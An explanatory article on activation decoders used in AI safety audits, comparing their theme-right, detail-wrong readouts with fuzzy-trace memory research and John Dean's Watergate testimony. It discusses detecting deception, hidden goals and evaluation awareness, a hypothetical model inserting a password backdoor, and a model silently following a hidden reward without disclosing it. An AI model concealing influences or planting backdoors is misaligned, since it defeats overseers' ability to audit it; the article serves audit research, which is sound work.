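# What gist-level readouts of model internals can and cannot catch in safety audits

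## Turning a model's activations into text for a safety audit

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in another language model's internal numbers, called activations, and produces English text about them. Auditors checking a model for dangerous behaviour use decoders to look for things its own output may leave out, such as deception, hidden goals or awareness of being tested. The practice is about a year old. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) introduced one of the two main designs at the end of 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the other, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the following May. That November, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) described NLAs as common in pre-release audits, though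 both of its examples come from Anthropic, which developed the method.

The text a decoder produces, called its readout, is usually right about the theme but unreliable about the specifics. How an auditor can use a readout depends a good deal on how the decoder was trained to write it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that much of this research uses, has 36 of them. Every layer adds something to the vector. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part (the MLP) transforms what is already at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running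 sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h(layer ℓ) = h(input) + everything that attention and MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation here is its value at one layer for one token, so an auditor has to choose which token and which layer to read. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so an activation can carry information about its own token and earlier ones, plus whatever the model has prepared for later tokens. Most decoders read from the middle or later layers, where the vectors hold more information about the meaning of a passage and less about the spelling of the current word.

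Nobody can read these vectors directly. Concepts seem to lie along directions in activation space, and each direction combines many of a vector's entries. A widely held hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than the vectors have entries. If so, each entry contributes to many unrelated concepts.

### Why a transcript may not be enough

A model's output may not reveal what influenced it, as a small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for a random odd number between 0 and 100. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, they put a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to replicate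 through Anthropic's public interface.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is of limited help, because it relies on an honest answer, which is in doubt when the worry is deception. The model also processes the whole conversation again, so it may connect clues that played no part the first time. This second problem is serious for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the auditor wants to know whether the model recognised the test while it was acting. If it did, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use.

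Before decoders, researchers examined activations with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to detect one property in activations, such as whether a statement is true. It takes little compute to run, but each new property needs a new probe. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. A person or another model then has to work out what each entry represents. Decoders remove that step because their output is already in English.

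### Activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, which first circulated in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) introduced the idea of asking arbitrary questions about an activation. Activations do not come with correct English labels, so the researchers created their own. A control prompt tells the model to behave in a certain way ("Imagine you are a pirate"), an ordinary question follows ("What color is the sky?"), and another language model writes question-and-answer pairs about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate." The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study and learns to produce the answer when given the activations and the question.

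For some of the training data, Pan and colleagues withheld the activations of the control prompt itself so that the decoder couldn't simply read the word "pirate" from them. The decoder instead had to learn to find the traces of the instruction that attention carries forward into the activations of later tokens. The full dataset had 16,732 examples.

Karvonen and colleagues kept this arrangement and made the training much broader. Their decoder, the activation oracle (AO), also begins as a copy of the target model, the one under audit. The auditor runs the target on some text and saves the activations of one or more tokens from a chosen layer. Then the auditor writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question in plain English. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software steps in after its second layer and adds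 each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h, so the same oracle can take vectors from different layers without retuning. It can also take the difference between two models' activations on the same text, to examine what further training changed. Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting h, as in LatentQA, but found that vector lengths at this point in the model grew 100,000-fold during training.

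The training set has about a million examples, of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | What the oracle learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden system prompt, from the LatentQA data | 64,000 | A short answer, e.g. "Formal and professional" to a question about the assistant's tone |
| Seven existing classification datasets, reworded as questions | 336,000 | Yes or no, e.g. to "Is this statement true?" |
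| Context prediction on web pages and chat logs | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the activations |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate unlimited examples, and adding it improved results on most of the tests. But it makes up 60 per cent of the training examples, and these train the oracle to reproduce the text around an activation. This raises the concern of text inversion, in which an oracle may recover the nearby input and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. Training took only about ten hours on a single high-end GPU for Qwen3-8B. The Claude Haiku 3.5 version overwrote vectors where the others added them, read a single middle layer and predicted only earlier text, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of the open models.

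In one test of an oracle, the target model has been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. This target is a model organism, which means researchers deliberately trained it to have a known flaw or secret so that they could test audit methods against a known answer. The auditor asks the model for the word, the model refuses, and the auditor saves the activation at the token that opens the model's turn. The auditor then gives the oracle this activation and asks, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, not from the fine-tuned copy.

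Yes-or-no questions need more care. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gave an oracle activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the target's depth and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers asked again with the two options swapped, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. They also compared the scores it assigned to the two words, which hold more information than the single word it would have written. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) supports comparing scores because it found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question, while their scores still separate the true cases from the false.

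The same researchers overhauled the oracle's training in mid-2026. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that might be answerable from the first half's activations but not from its text. They also fed the oracle five neighbouring layers at once, took training text from the target's own output, and injected the activations more strongly. The score on their benchmark, where zero is chance level, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions contributed more than any other change. The researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the better oracles are mainly less vague and easier to use.

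### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to think of a question to ask an activation oracle, but an NLA can describe an activation without one. The main phase of NLA training also needs no labelled answers, because descriptions are scored by how well the activation can be rebuilt from them.

The method uses three copies of the same model. The target stays frozen and supplies activations. The verbalizer writes a description of one activation, and the reconstructor produces a vector from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, calls this a round trip from activation to text and back.

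The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to write four or five snippets describing a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces its embedding (the vector that would normally represent it at the model's input) with the activation, scaled by a constant. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description inside its own short prompt, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

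These copies don't work without further training, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points, save the activation of the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage by describing the four or five features most important for a language model's prediction of what comes next. Each summary is in effect a guess at a reader's internal state. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During this stage, no one checks the summaries against what the activations contain. The verbalizer learns what a plausible account of a passage looks like, and it keeps the style of those summaries through all the later training.

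After the warm start the two models train together on a single quantity, the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through the text it outputs. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and training makes the more successful descriptions more likely. L does not require the descriptions to be true or in English. A separate penalty and the warm start keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising.

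Those scores usually appear as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation over the whole corpus, so the denominator is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than this, and 1 means a perfect copy. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows as training continues.

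Those figures are limited evidence of a readout's accuracy. FVE uses squared errors, so at an FVE of 0.7 the typical error is still about 55 per cent as long as the error from guessing the average. FVE also measures the distance between vectors, not the share of sentences in a readout that are true. Among the three Claude models in the study, the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but the best results on four of five tests of what its readouts contained, although differences between the models make that comparison harder to interpret.

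Newer variants give the verbalizer more input. Working with Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing give it activations from 28 layers and a weighted blend of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer. In a short final training phase, they also use a language model to reward claims that the input text supports and penalise claims that it contradicts.

### A login system, and two kinds of content

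Suppose a company asks a model to fix its login system. The model edits the file that checks passwords, and an auditor runs a decoder on an activation from the middle of the edit. The readout is "working on authentication code, security concern".

The readout would be true whether the model has noticed that the system accepts expired sessions and is fixing the flaw, or is adding a branch that lets one particular username in without a password. The word "concern" does not distinguish the two cases, since it could describe worry about an existing flaw or alertness to the risk of planting one.

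Memory researchers distinguish gist from verbatim detail. Gist is the overall meaning of something, such as its topic, intent or tone. Verbatim detail is the exact content, such as names, numbers, wording, and who did what to whom. The login readout has the gist, or at least the topic and some of the tone, but it lacks the line that changed, the username, and whether a check is being added or removed. Only those details distinguish a repair from a backdoor. Intent counts as gist by this definition, but here an auditor cannot determine it without some of the detail.

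A longer readout might add detail, such as "patching an injection flaw in the admin search page". If no such page exists, this is a confabulation, a fluent and specific claim that is false or unsupported (the term doesn't imply intent to deceive). The added detail would make the readout look more useful than the vague version, even though it would be worse.

The auditor can see a crude backdoor by reading the code. Readouts matter more when the code is ambiguous, as with a faulty check that could be a mistake or sabotage. The auditor then needs to know what the model was representing as it wrote the line.

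### Four jobs for a readout

Audits put readouts to quite different uses, and a decoder that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Screening means searching a large number of transcripts for the few that a person should review. A theme is roughly what the auditor needs for this, and the main obstacle is the amount of text to generate. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every activation in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. To screen for evaluation awareness, they instead sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any readout referred to a test. Bazzani and Mossing average the activations over windows of up to 256 tokens and take one readout per window, which preserves a signal that persists across the window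 but dilutes one that appears at a single token. In the login case, a screen for security themes would flag the backdoor, but it would also flag every honest security fix.

Suggesting hypotheses is the least demanding use of readouts, because a wrong suggestion wastes only some of the auditor's time and a right one can save weeks. For example, readouts from an early version of Opus 4.6 led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training data behind its tendency to reply in the wrong language. NLAs suit this work because the auditor doesn't have to guess the right question beforehand. Even a readout as general as "security concern" is a good reason to read the edited file closely.

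To confirm a specific charge, such as that the model knowingly let one username in without a password, the auditor needs accurate details and some idea of how likely they are to be right. Oracles offer little help in judging that likelihood. Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs were not trained to express uncertainty and will often answer even when confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) says that auditors need a confidence estimate, which current oracles lack. Anthropic reads its NLAs for themes and looks for independent corroboration before fully trusting a finding.

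Ruling out a charge is the most demanding use of a readout, because the auditor has to draw a conclusion from what it omits. Both designs are selective. An oracle answers the question it is given, and Anthropic warns in a post introducing the oracles that they are not exhaustive and will miss what nobody thought to ask. An NLA has only a few hundred tokens and uses them for whatever helps rebuild the vector. The choice of layer can also determine what appears in the readout. With one model organism, an NLA that read from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the concept behind the model's hidden motive, but NLAs at two thirds of the depth did not. If the login readout doesn't mention a backdoor, there may be no backdoor. The plan may also have been at another token or layer, or it may have been in the same activation but left out of the readout in favor of the words "authentication code".

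## How human memory keeps meaning, loses detail and invents what is missing

People usually remember what a conversation was about long after they forget its wording. They also sometimes remember remarks that nobody made, which tend to fit the meaning of what was said. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, explains both facts by proposing that people form two separate memories of the same event.

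### Two memories of one event

According to the theory, someone who hears a sentence stores a verbatim trace and a gist trace of it at the same time. *The role of phantom recollection in false recall* (Marche and Brainerd, 2012) sets out the theory's other assumptions. People retrieve the two traces separately, and they rely more on gist as time passes because verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner. When someone judges a false item that fits the gist, the gist trace makes the item seem right, while a verbatim trace of what really happened can expose it as wrong.

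Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, a review of the theory, rejects the older but still popular view that people store the wording first, extract the meaning from it and then let the wording go. If people store the wording and the meaning in parallel, a witness's good memory for the meaning of an event is not, by itself, evidence that the details are right.

Memory for meaning and memory for exact detail can each occur without the other. Reyna cites experiments in which a word such as "doctor" flashes up too briefly for people to recognise it later. The word still speeds up their response to "nurse", so they have picked up something of its meaning without any usable memory of the word itself. People can also store nonsense syllables for a while, even though the syllables have no meaning. This memory fades quickly, and people soon stop falsely recognising similar syllables, whereas false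 recognition based on meaning is stable over time.

Gist also comes at several levels of precision. Suppose a patient hears that one operation carries a 2 per cent risk of a stroke and another a 6 per cent risk. The coarsest gist is categorical, that there is some risk rather than none. An ordinal gist is that the second operation is riskier than the first. A more exact gist is that the second is about three times as risky. The figures themselves are verbatim detail. People store several of these levels, and the theory predicts that they will reason with the coarsest one that lets them do the task. Consistent with this prediction, Reyna reports that people's choices often shift when experimenters describe the same options as losses instead of gains, and that the shift grows when the numbers are deleted from the problem.

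### Evidence that the two memories are separate

People can forget exact wording within a minute. In *A test of verbatim memory*, Wagers cites Sachs's 1967 experiment as evidence of how poorly people remember exact words. In the experiment, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard one test sentence and judged whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. For example, if the passage contained "The committee rejected the plan", then "The plan was rejected by the committee" would change the form, and "The committee approved the plan" would change the meaning.

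The test sentence came either immediately after the original or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage. When it came immediately, people were good at noticing every kind of change. After the extra syllables, they still noticed changes of meaning, but their performance on changes of form fell almost to chance. Wagers also points to research by Bates, Masling and Kintsch (1978) suggesting that people remember exact wording better in more natural situations than when they listen to recordings in a laboratory.

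This result shows that wording fades faster than meaning, but it doesn't show that the two memories are separate. It fits equally well with the older view that people extract the meaning and discard the words. Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, tested the separation more directly. They gave children sentences describing spatial or linear relationships. A child might hear that a bird is inside a cage and that the cage is under a table. "The bird is under the table" is then true and fits the gist, but the child never heard it. In the first experiment, the researchers told the children to accept only sentences they had heard, and tested them immediately and after a week.

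Reyna and Kiernan tested whether children who recognised an original sentence were more or less likely to accept the matching inference by mistake. If the two responses are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose children recognise 70 per cent of the originals and wrongly accept 40 per cent of the inferences. They should then do both on 28 per cent of the problems (0.7 × 0.4). If a single memory trace produced both responses, the overlap should be larger. Reyna and Kiernan found that the responses were independent. Changing the delay or the kind of relationship also moved the two responses in opposite directions. In a second experiment, when children were told to go by the meaning, those who recognised an original became more likely to accept its matching inference.

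A finding of independence is fairly weak evidence on its own, because a noisy test can hide a real connection. The stronger evidence is that the connection appears, and even reverses, under conditions that the theory specifies beforehand. Reyna describes three patterns for the same sentences:

| Condition | Relation between recognising an original and accepting a new sentence with the same meaning | Explanation in the theory |
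|---|---|---|
| Test after a short interval | None | People judge originals by wording and new sentences by gist |
| Test after a week | Positive | Gist is now the basis for accepting both |
| Originals repeated and tested sooner | Negative | People use the wording they remember to accept the original and reject the new sentence |

It is hard to see how a single fading trace could produce all three.

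What counts as detail depends on how much the memory covers. Who did what to whom is most of the meaning of a single sentence, but who made a particular remark in an hour's conversation is a detail that a listener can lose and still know what the conversation was about. An investigator sometimes needs that detail. *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children* argues that to evaluate a young child's statements, a listener needs to remember both the content of the conversation and its structure, such as whether the child volunteered a claim or was answering a question.

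### A word that was never on the list

The best-known laboratory method for producing false memories goes back to a 1959 study by James Deese. Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived it in *Creating False Memories*, and psychologists now call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure. The experimenter picks a word such as "sleep" and lists words that people associate with it, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", but leaves out "sleep" itself. People study the list and then try to recall it. Later they may take a recognition test, which mixes words from the list with new ones. The missing word is a related lure, a false item that shares the gist of the true ones.

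In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, which used lists of 12 words, people recalled the missing word 40 per cent of the time, even though they were tested immediately after hearing the list. In the second, which used 24 lists of 15 words, they recalled it 55 per cent of the time. Rates can be higher on recognition tests. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an experiment in which people said the missing words had been on the list 81 per cent of the time, and notes that this rate often approaches the rate for words that were on the list.

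Word lists differ widely in how often they produce false memories. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce them, and the most effective lists did so in 60 per cent or more of the people tested. Any figure for the rate of false memory therefore depends on which lists the experimenter chose.

Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the effect to the many words that share one meaning. Each word leaves its own verbatim trace, but every word on the list strengthens the same gist. Marche and Brainerd describe two routes by which people then recall a word. In direct access, a person retrieves the verbatim trace and simply reads the word off. In reconstruction, the person starts from partial information, usually about meaning. Someone who remembers only "farm animal" might generate "cow", "sheep", "horse" and "pig", and then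 report whichever ones feel familiar enough. The probability of recalling a word on a first test is then:

P(recall) = D + (1 − D) × R × J

D is the probability of direct access, R is the probability that the person can reconstruct the word when direct access fails, and J is the probability that the reconstructed word feels familiar enough to report. If D is 0.4, R is 0.5 and J is 0.6, the person recalls the word 58 per cent of the time, and 18 of those percentage points come from reconstruction.

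Gist therefore supports both true and false memories. It lets people recover a word whose verbatim trace they have lost, but the same process will also generate a word that was never on the list if it fits. The gist "farm animal" doesn't indicate whether the list contained a cow or a sheep. The familiarity check offers little protection against a related lure, because the lure is familiar for the same reason as a true item. Someone who never reconstructed anything from gist would make fewer of these errors but would also remember much less.

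Reyna notes that the theory also predicts that false memories based on meaning should be more consistent over time than true ones, because a true memory rests at first on a verbatim trace, which fades, while a false memory rests on gist from the beginning. An interviewer who treats a witness's unchanging story as a sign of truth could therefore be wrong. The theory also predicts that these errors increase from childhood to adulthood, since adults are better at connecting the meanings of different words. Experiments have confirmed this increase, even though adults do better than children on most memory tasks.

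### Vivid memories of things that never happened

A person can accept a related lure without feeling sure about it. *False memory for orthographically versus semantically similar words in adolescents with dyslexia* lists three reasons people accept such lures. The lure may bring back the gist without any verbatim trace, the person may be guessing, or they may have a phantom recollection, a vivid experience of remembering something that never occurred.

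Researchers often ask people to label each word they accept as previously studied. People answer "remember" if they can recall encountering the word and "know" if it only seems familiar. In ordinary recognition experiments, the label is a good guide to whether they studied the word. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran, in *The Two Recollections*, cite a review of 80 sets of data in which 93 per cent of "remember" answers went to words that people had studied. Only about a quarter of false acceptances came with a "remember" answer.

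For DRM lists, by contrast, Marche and Brainerd give a figure of 60 to 70 per cent. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection* reviews experiments in which people can give as many "remember" answers for false memories as for true ones. Vividness therefore helps to distinguish true memories from false ones when the false items are unrelated to the true ones, but does so poorly when they share the same gist.

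These labels depend on people's ability to judge their own experience. Brainerd et al. (2001), in *Conjoint recognition and phantom recollection*, avoided this problem by estimating phantom recollection from what people accepted and rejected under different instructions. Phantom recollection contributed more to false recognition than simple familiarity did, both for the critical missing word and for other related lures.

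Marche and Brainerd found high levels of this kind of false memory in free recall too, where no test word prompts it. This is surprising because a word that was never on the list has no verbatim trace, so its D in the recall equation should be zero. Yet people sometimes produced such words as if by direct access. A lure recalled this way enters the person's answer without a familiarity check.

Fuzzy-trace theory has an explanation, though it is more speculative than the rest. When many items share a meaning, the gist becomes so strong that retrieving it feels like reliving an event. People may also mistake surviving fragments of verbatim traces, such as the sound of a voice or the look of a word, for memories of a lure that fits the gist closely.

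Brainerd, Gomes and Moran propose that recollection comes in two forms with opposite effects. Suppose a person studies a list containing "couch" and is then tested on "sofa". In target recollection, the person remembers "couch", notices the mismatch and rejects "sofa". In context recollection, the person remembers something that accompanied "couch", such as the colour of the letters or a passing thought about a living room. Those details are real, but they make the person more likely to believe that "sofa" was on the list.

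This would explain why some conditions that make people report more recollection of true items reduce false memories, while others increase them. False memories fall when people see pictures instead of words, when each item is repeated and when lists are shorter. They rise when people study each item for longer, pay full attention to it or think about its meaning. A witness who offers more surrounding detail may therefore be no more likely to be right about the central claim.

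### How people reject a lure

Target recollection is the basis of recollection rejection, in which someone rejects a related lure because they remember the exact detail that contradicts it. *Recollection rejection* (Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of someone who studied "couch" and is then shown "sofa". "Sofa" feels familiar, but it sometimes also brings back the verbatim trace of "couch", and the mismatch then outweighs the familiarity.

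Part of the evidence comes from timing. As people take longer to respond, they falsely accept lures more often at first, then less often. This is the expected pattern if a lure feels familiar before people can retrieve the detail that contradicts it.

A remembered detail can rule out a lure only if the two are incompatible. *Children's Use of Memory Editing Strategies to Reject Source Misinformation* (2018) defines recollection rejection as a search for memories that can logically disconfirm that an event took place. Remembering "bed" doesn't disconfirm "sleep", because one list could contain both, which may be partly why the DRM illusion is so hard to resist. But someone who clearly remembers being in Rome on a certain evening can reject any account that places them in Paris then, however well it fits the rest of the trip.

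Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues predict that the method can also lead people to edit true events out of their reports, an error they call erroneous recollection rejection.

People can also reject a lure because a detail they expect to remember is missing. *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults* (1999) calls one version of this the distinctiveness heuristic. People who studied pictures expect to remember a picture for every true item, so if "sofa" brings no picture to mind, they conclude that it wasn't there. Studying pictures reduced false recognition in both younger and older adults, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers changed the study conditions to make the heuristic ineffective. A missing detail is informative only if the person would probably have remembered it had the item been real. Recollection rejection doesn't need that assumption, because it relies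 on a detail that the person does remember.

### A rival explanation: spreading associations

The main alternative to fuzzy-trace theory is activation-monitoring theory, which does not assume a separate memory for gist. It holds that words in memory form a network of associations, so hearing "bed" partly activates "sleep". Hearing "rest" activates it further, and after a dozen such words "sleep" may come to mind by itself. The person then has to work out where the word came from. Alakbarova et al. (2021) describe the false memory as a failure of this monitoring step, in which people mistake a word they generated for one they perceived.

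The two theories are hard to separate with DRM lists, because "sleep" is both a word that the list brings to mind and a good summary of the list. Researchers have tried to separate them by measuring two properties of a list. Backward associative strength is how readily the words on the list bring the missing word to mind. Inter-item connectivity is how strongly the words on the list are linked to one another. According to activation-monitoring theory, backward associative strength is the main cause of the illusion. If a shared gist were the cause, one might expect closely connected words to produce more false memories, since they should make the theme more obvious.

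Knott, Dewhurst and Howe, in *What factors underlie associative and categorical memory illusions*, varied both backward strength and connectivity. Lists with high backward strength and low connectivity produced the most false memories in both recall and recognition tests, which favours the associative account. A fuzzy-trace theorist could reply that closely connected words are also easier to remember exactly, which would help people reject the lure, but there would need to be separate evidence for this. Knott and colleagues describe a growing consensus that associative strength is the key factor in this procedure. *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children’s and Adults’ Memory Illusions*, which presents a related account, also found that false recall depended on backward strength.

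Reyna, who co-founded fuzzy-trace theory and so is not a neutral judge, bases her case against association on other evidence. False memories are stable over time, and she argues that experiments have ruled out activation during study or testing as the reason. Association is also hard to reconcile with the sentence experiments, in which the same sentences show independence, positive dependence or negative dependence under different conditions. She accepts that someone could devise an associative explanation for any of these results afterwards, but thinks a theory deserves more credit for predicting them.

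On this evidence, association better predicts which word lists produce false memories, and fuzzy-trace theory better explains how memory for sentences changes over time. Both could be partly right, since a word can come to mind by association and then seem genuine because it fits the gist. Neither theory covers every kind of false memory. *The distinctions of false and fuzzy memories* (1998) credits fuzzy-trace theory with explaining why people accept related lures, but finds it less successful at explaining errors from outside suggestion, such as a leading question.

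### John Dean and the White House tapes

Recalling a word list is very different from giving sworn testimony. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) examines a case in which a national investigation relied heavily on one man's memory and a recording later turned up. In June 1972 police arrested five men in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington, and senior officials in Richard Nixon's White House began to cover up their own involvement. John Dean, the president's counsel, was central to the cover-up. A year later he described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in a 245-page statement.

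Dean had no notes or diary, so he went through newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he had been doing at the time of each story. He told the senators that he could remember the gist of a conversation but could not repeat the exact words. Some writers were so impressed that they called him "the human tape recorder". Soon afterwards the committee learned that a tape recorder had captured every conversation in the president's office.

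Neisser compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two meetings, the only ones it covered for which an apparently unedited transcript was available. The first was on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted seven men, none of them a senior official. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, had kept him informed, and praised Dean's work. According to Dean, Nixon was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean said he replied that others had done more difficult things and warned that the cover-up might one day unravel.

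According to Neisser, "hardly a word of Dean's account is true." In the opening minutes Dean described, Nixon made none of the remarks Dean attributed to him. Nixon did praise Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean didn't remember this striking phrase. Dean's account of warning Nixon was also false. He actually told Nixon that nothing was going to "come crashing down to our surprise".

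Dean had got the gist of this part of the conversation wrong as well as the wording, and in the case of the warning he had reversed the gist. Neisser thinks Dean remembered the meeting as he wished it had gone. He doesn't think Dean was lying, partly because the real conversation was just as incriminating for Nixon as the invented one.

Close questioning did not reveal the problem, even though Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean repeatedly for Nixon's exact words. At first Dean admitted that he couldn't recall one remark and described another as an inference. But he eventually agreed that a compliment he attributed to Nixon was close to the exact language. He also insisted that he had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspects that the exchange increased Dean's credibility, because he seemed to have a good memory for gist and for an occasional exact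 phrase.

Dean remembered the second meeting, on March 21, 1973, much better. He spent the first hour alone with Nixon, delivering a report he had prepared, and his testimony gave the report's gist correctly. He also came close to quoting his own remark about a cancer growing on the presidency, a phrase he had planned and used more than once. But he forgot almost all of the rest of the meeting, after Haldeman joined them.

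On March 21, Nixon said several times that he could get a million dollars for the Watergate defendants, who were demanding money. Dean remembered this but placed it in a meeting on March 13. He said he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair and leaned towards Haldeman as he said it. The transcript for March 13 contains no such remark, so someone who checked Dean's story against that transcript alone might have concluded that he had made it up.

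Dean was nevertheless right that there was a cover-up in the White House, that Nixon knew about it, and that Nixon was willing to pay for silence. The tapes supported this, and several of the most senior officials went to prison. Neisser argues that Dean had remembered what many conversations had in common and then expressed it through particular scenes that had not happened as he described them. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that feels like one episode but represents a whole series. Much as with the word lists, a run of related experiences leaves a strong memory of what they share and a convincing false memory of something that fits.

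Fuzzy-trace theory does not fully explain Dean's errors. Many of them made him look more important or more far-sighted than he had been, and the theory does not account for vanity. Neisser also cautions that one man's testimony can't show how common such memories are, and guesses that Dean reconstructed more than most people would. A senator who believed Dean would have been right about whether Nixon knew of the cover-up, but wrong about whether anyone had warned Nixon in September that it might fail.

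## How much theme and how much detail decoders recover

A decoder's readout is easier to check than John Dean's testimony, which Neisser could compare with transcripts of only two meetings. The researcher chose the text that produced the activation, so they can check each claim in the readout against that text. Researchers have done this for several kinds of decoder and usually find, as expected, that decoders recover theme better than detail. The size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers ask and how they grade the answers, and on one large test decoders seemed to recover detail better than theme.

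Most of these comparisons cover only the text the model was reading. A readout may also describe what the model believes or intends, and there is no original text to check those claims against.

### Checking an NLA's claims against the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on text resembling pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims in each readout that the text could confirm or refute, and judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. For one passage about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, a claim about theme might be that the passage concerns those records, while a claim about an entity might be that it mentions a historical figure named Jungjong. The most specific claims included supposed quotations.

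The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For instance, the NLA's output included a false claim that the Korean passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals. This error closely resembles a related lure from the memory experiments. The annals exist, and a passage on this subject could easily have cited them, so someone who knew only the topic would have no reason to doubt the claim.

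The results are approximate because Haiku 4.5, the judge, made some mistakes. The researchers call the overall rate of false claims substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training even as the readouts became more informative on other tests. The problem is at least as serious in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that more than three quarters of those NLAs' assertions were not supported by the source text.

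In one of their examples, a passage explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout correctly indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two share some letters with "Grizzell", so some of the spelling may have survived, but nobody could work out the real name from them.

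Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones without consulting the text. The first was to run the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a passage and count how often the claims in the final readout also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This makes sense if neighbouring activations share information about the passage while the NLA's false claims vary from token to token. This method may work less well for related lures, because the theme that suggests them also persists across tokens.

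The second test was to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. If a claim describes something in the activation, the reconstructor should do worse without it. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting on-topic false claims also hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones, presumably because even a false detail can convey the right theme. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

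Accurate reconstruction can depend little on whether an NLA's statements are true. In a more extreme experiment, Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, gave an NLA a warm start on entirely implausible statements about what a model might be thinking. After training, 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible, but it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as NLAs with a normal warm start.

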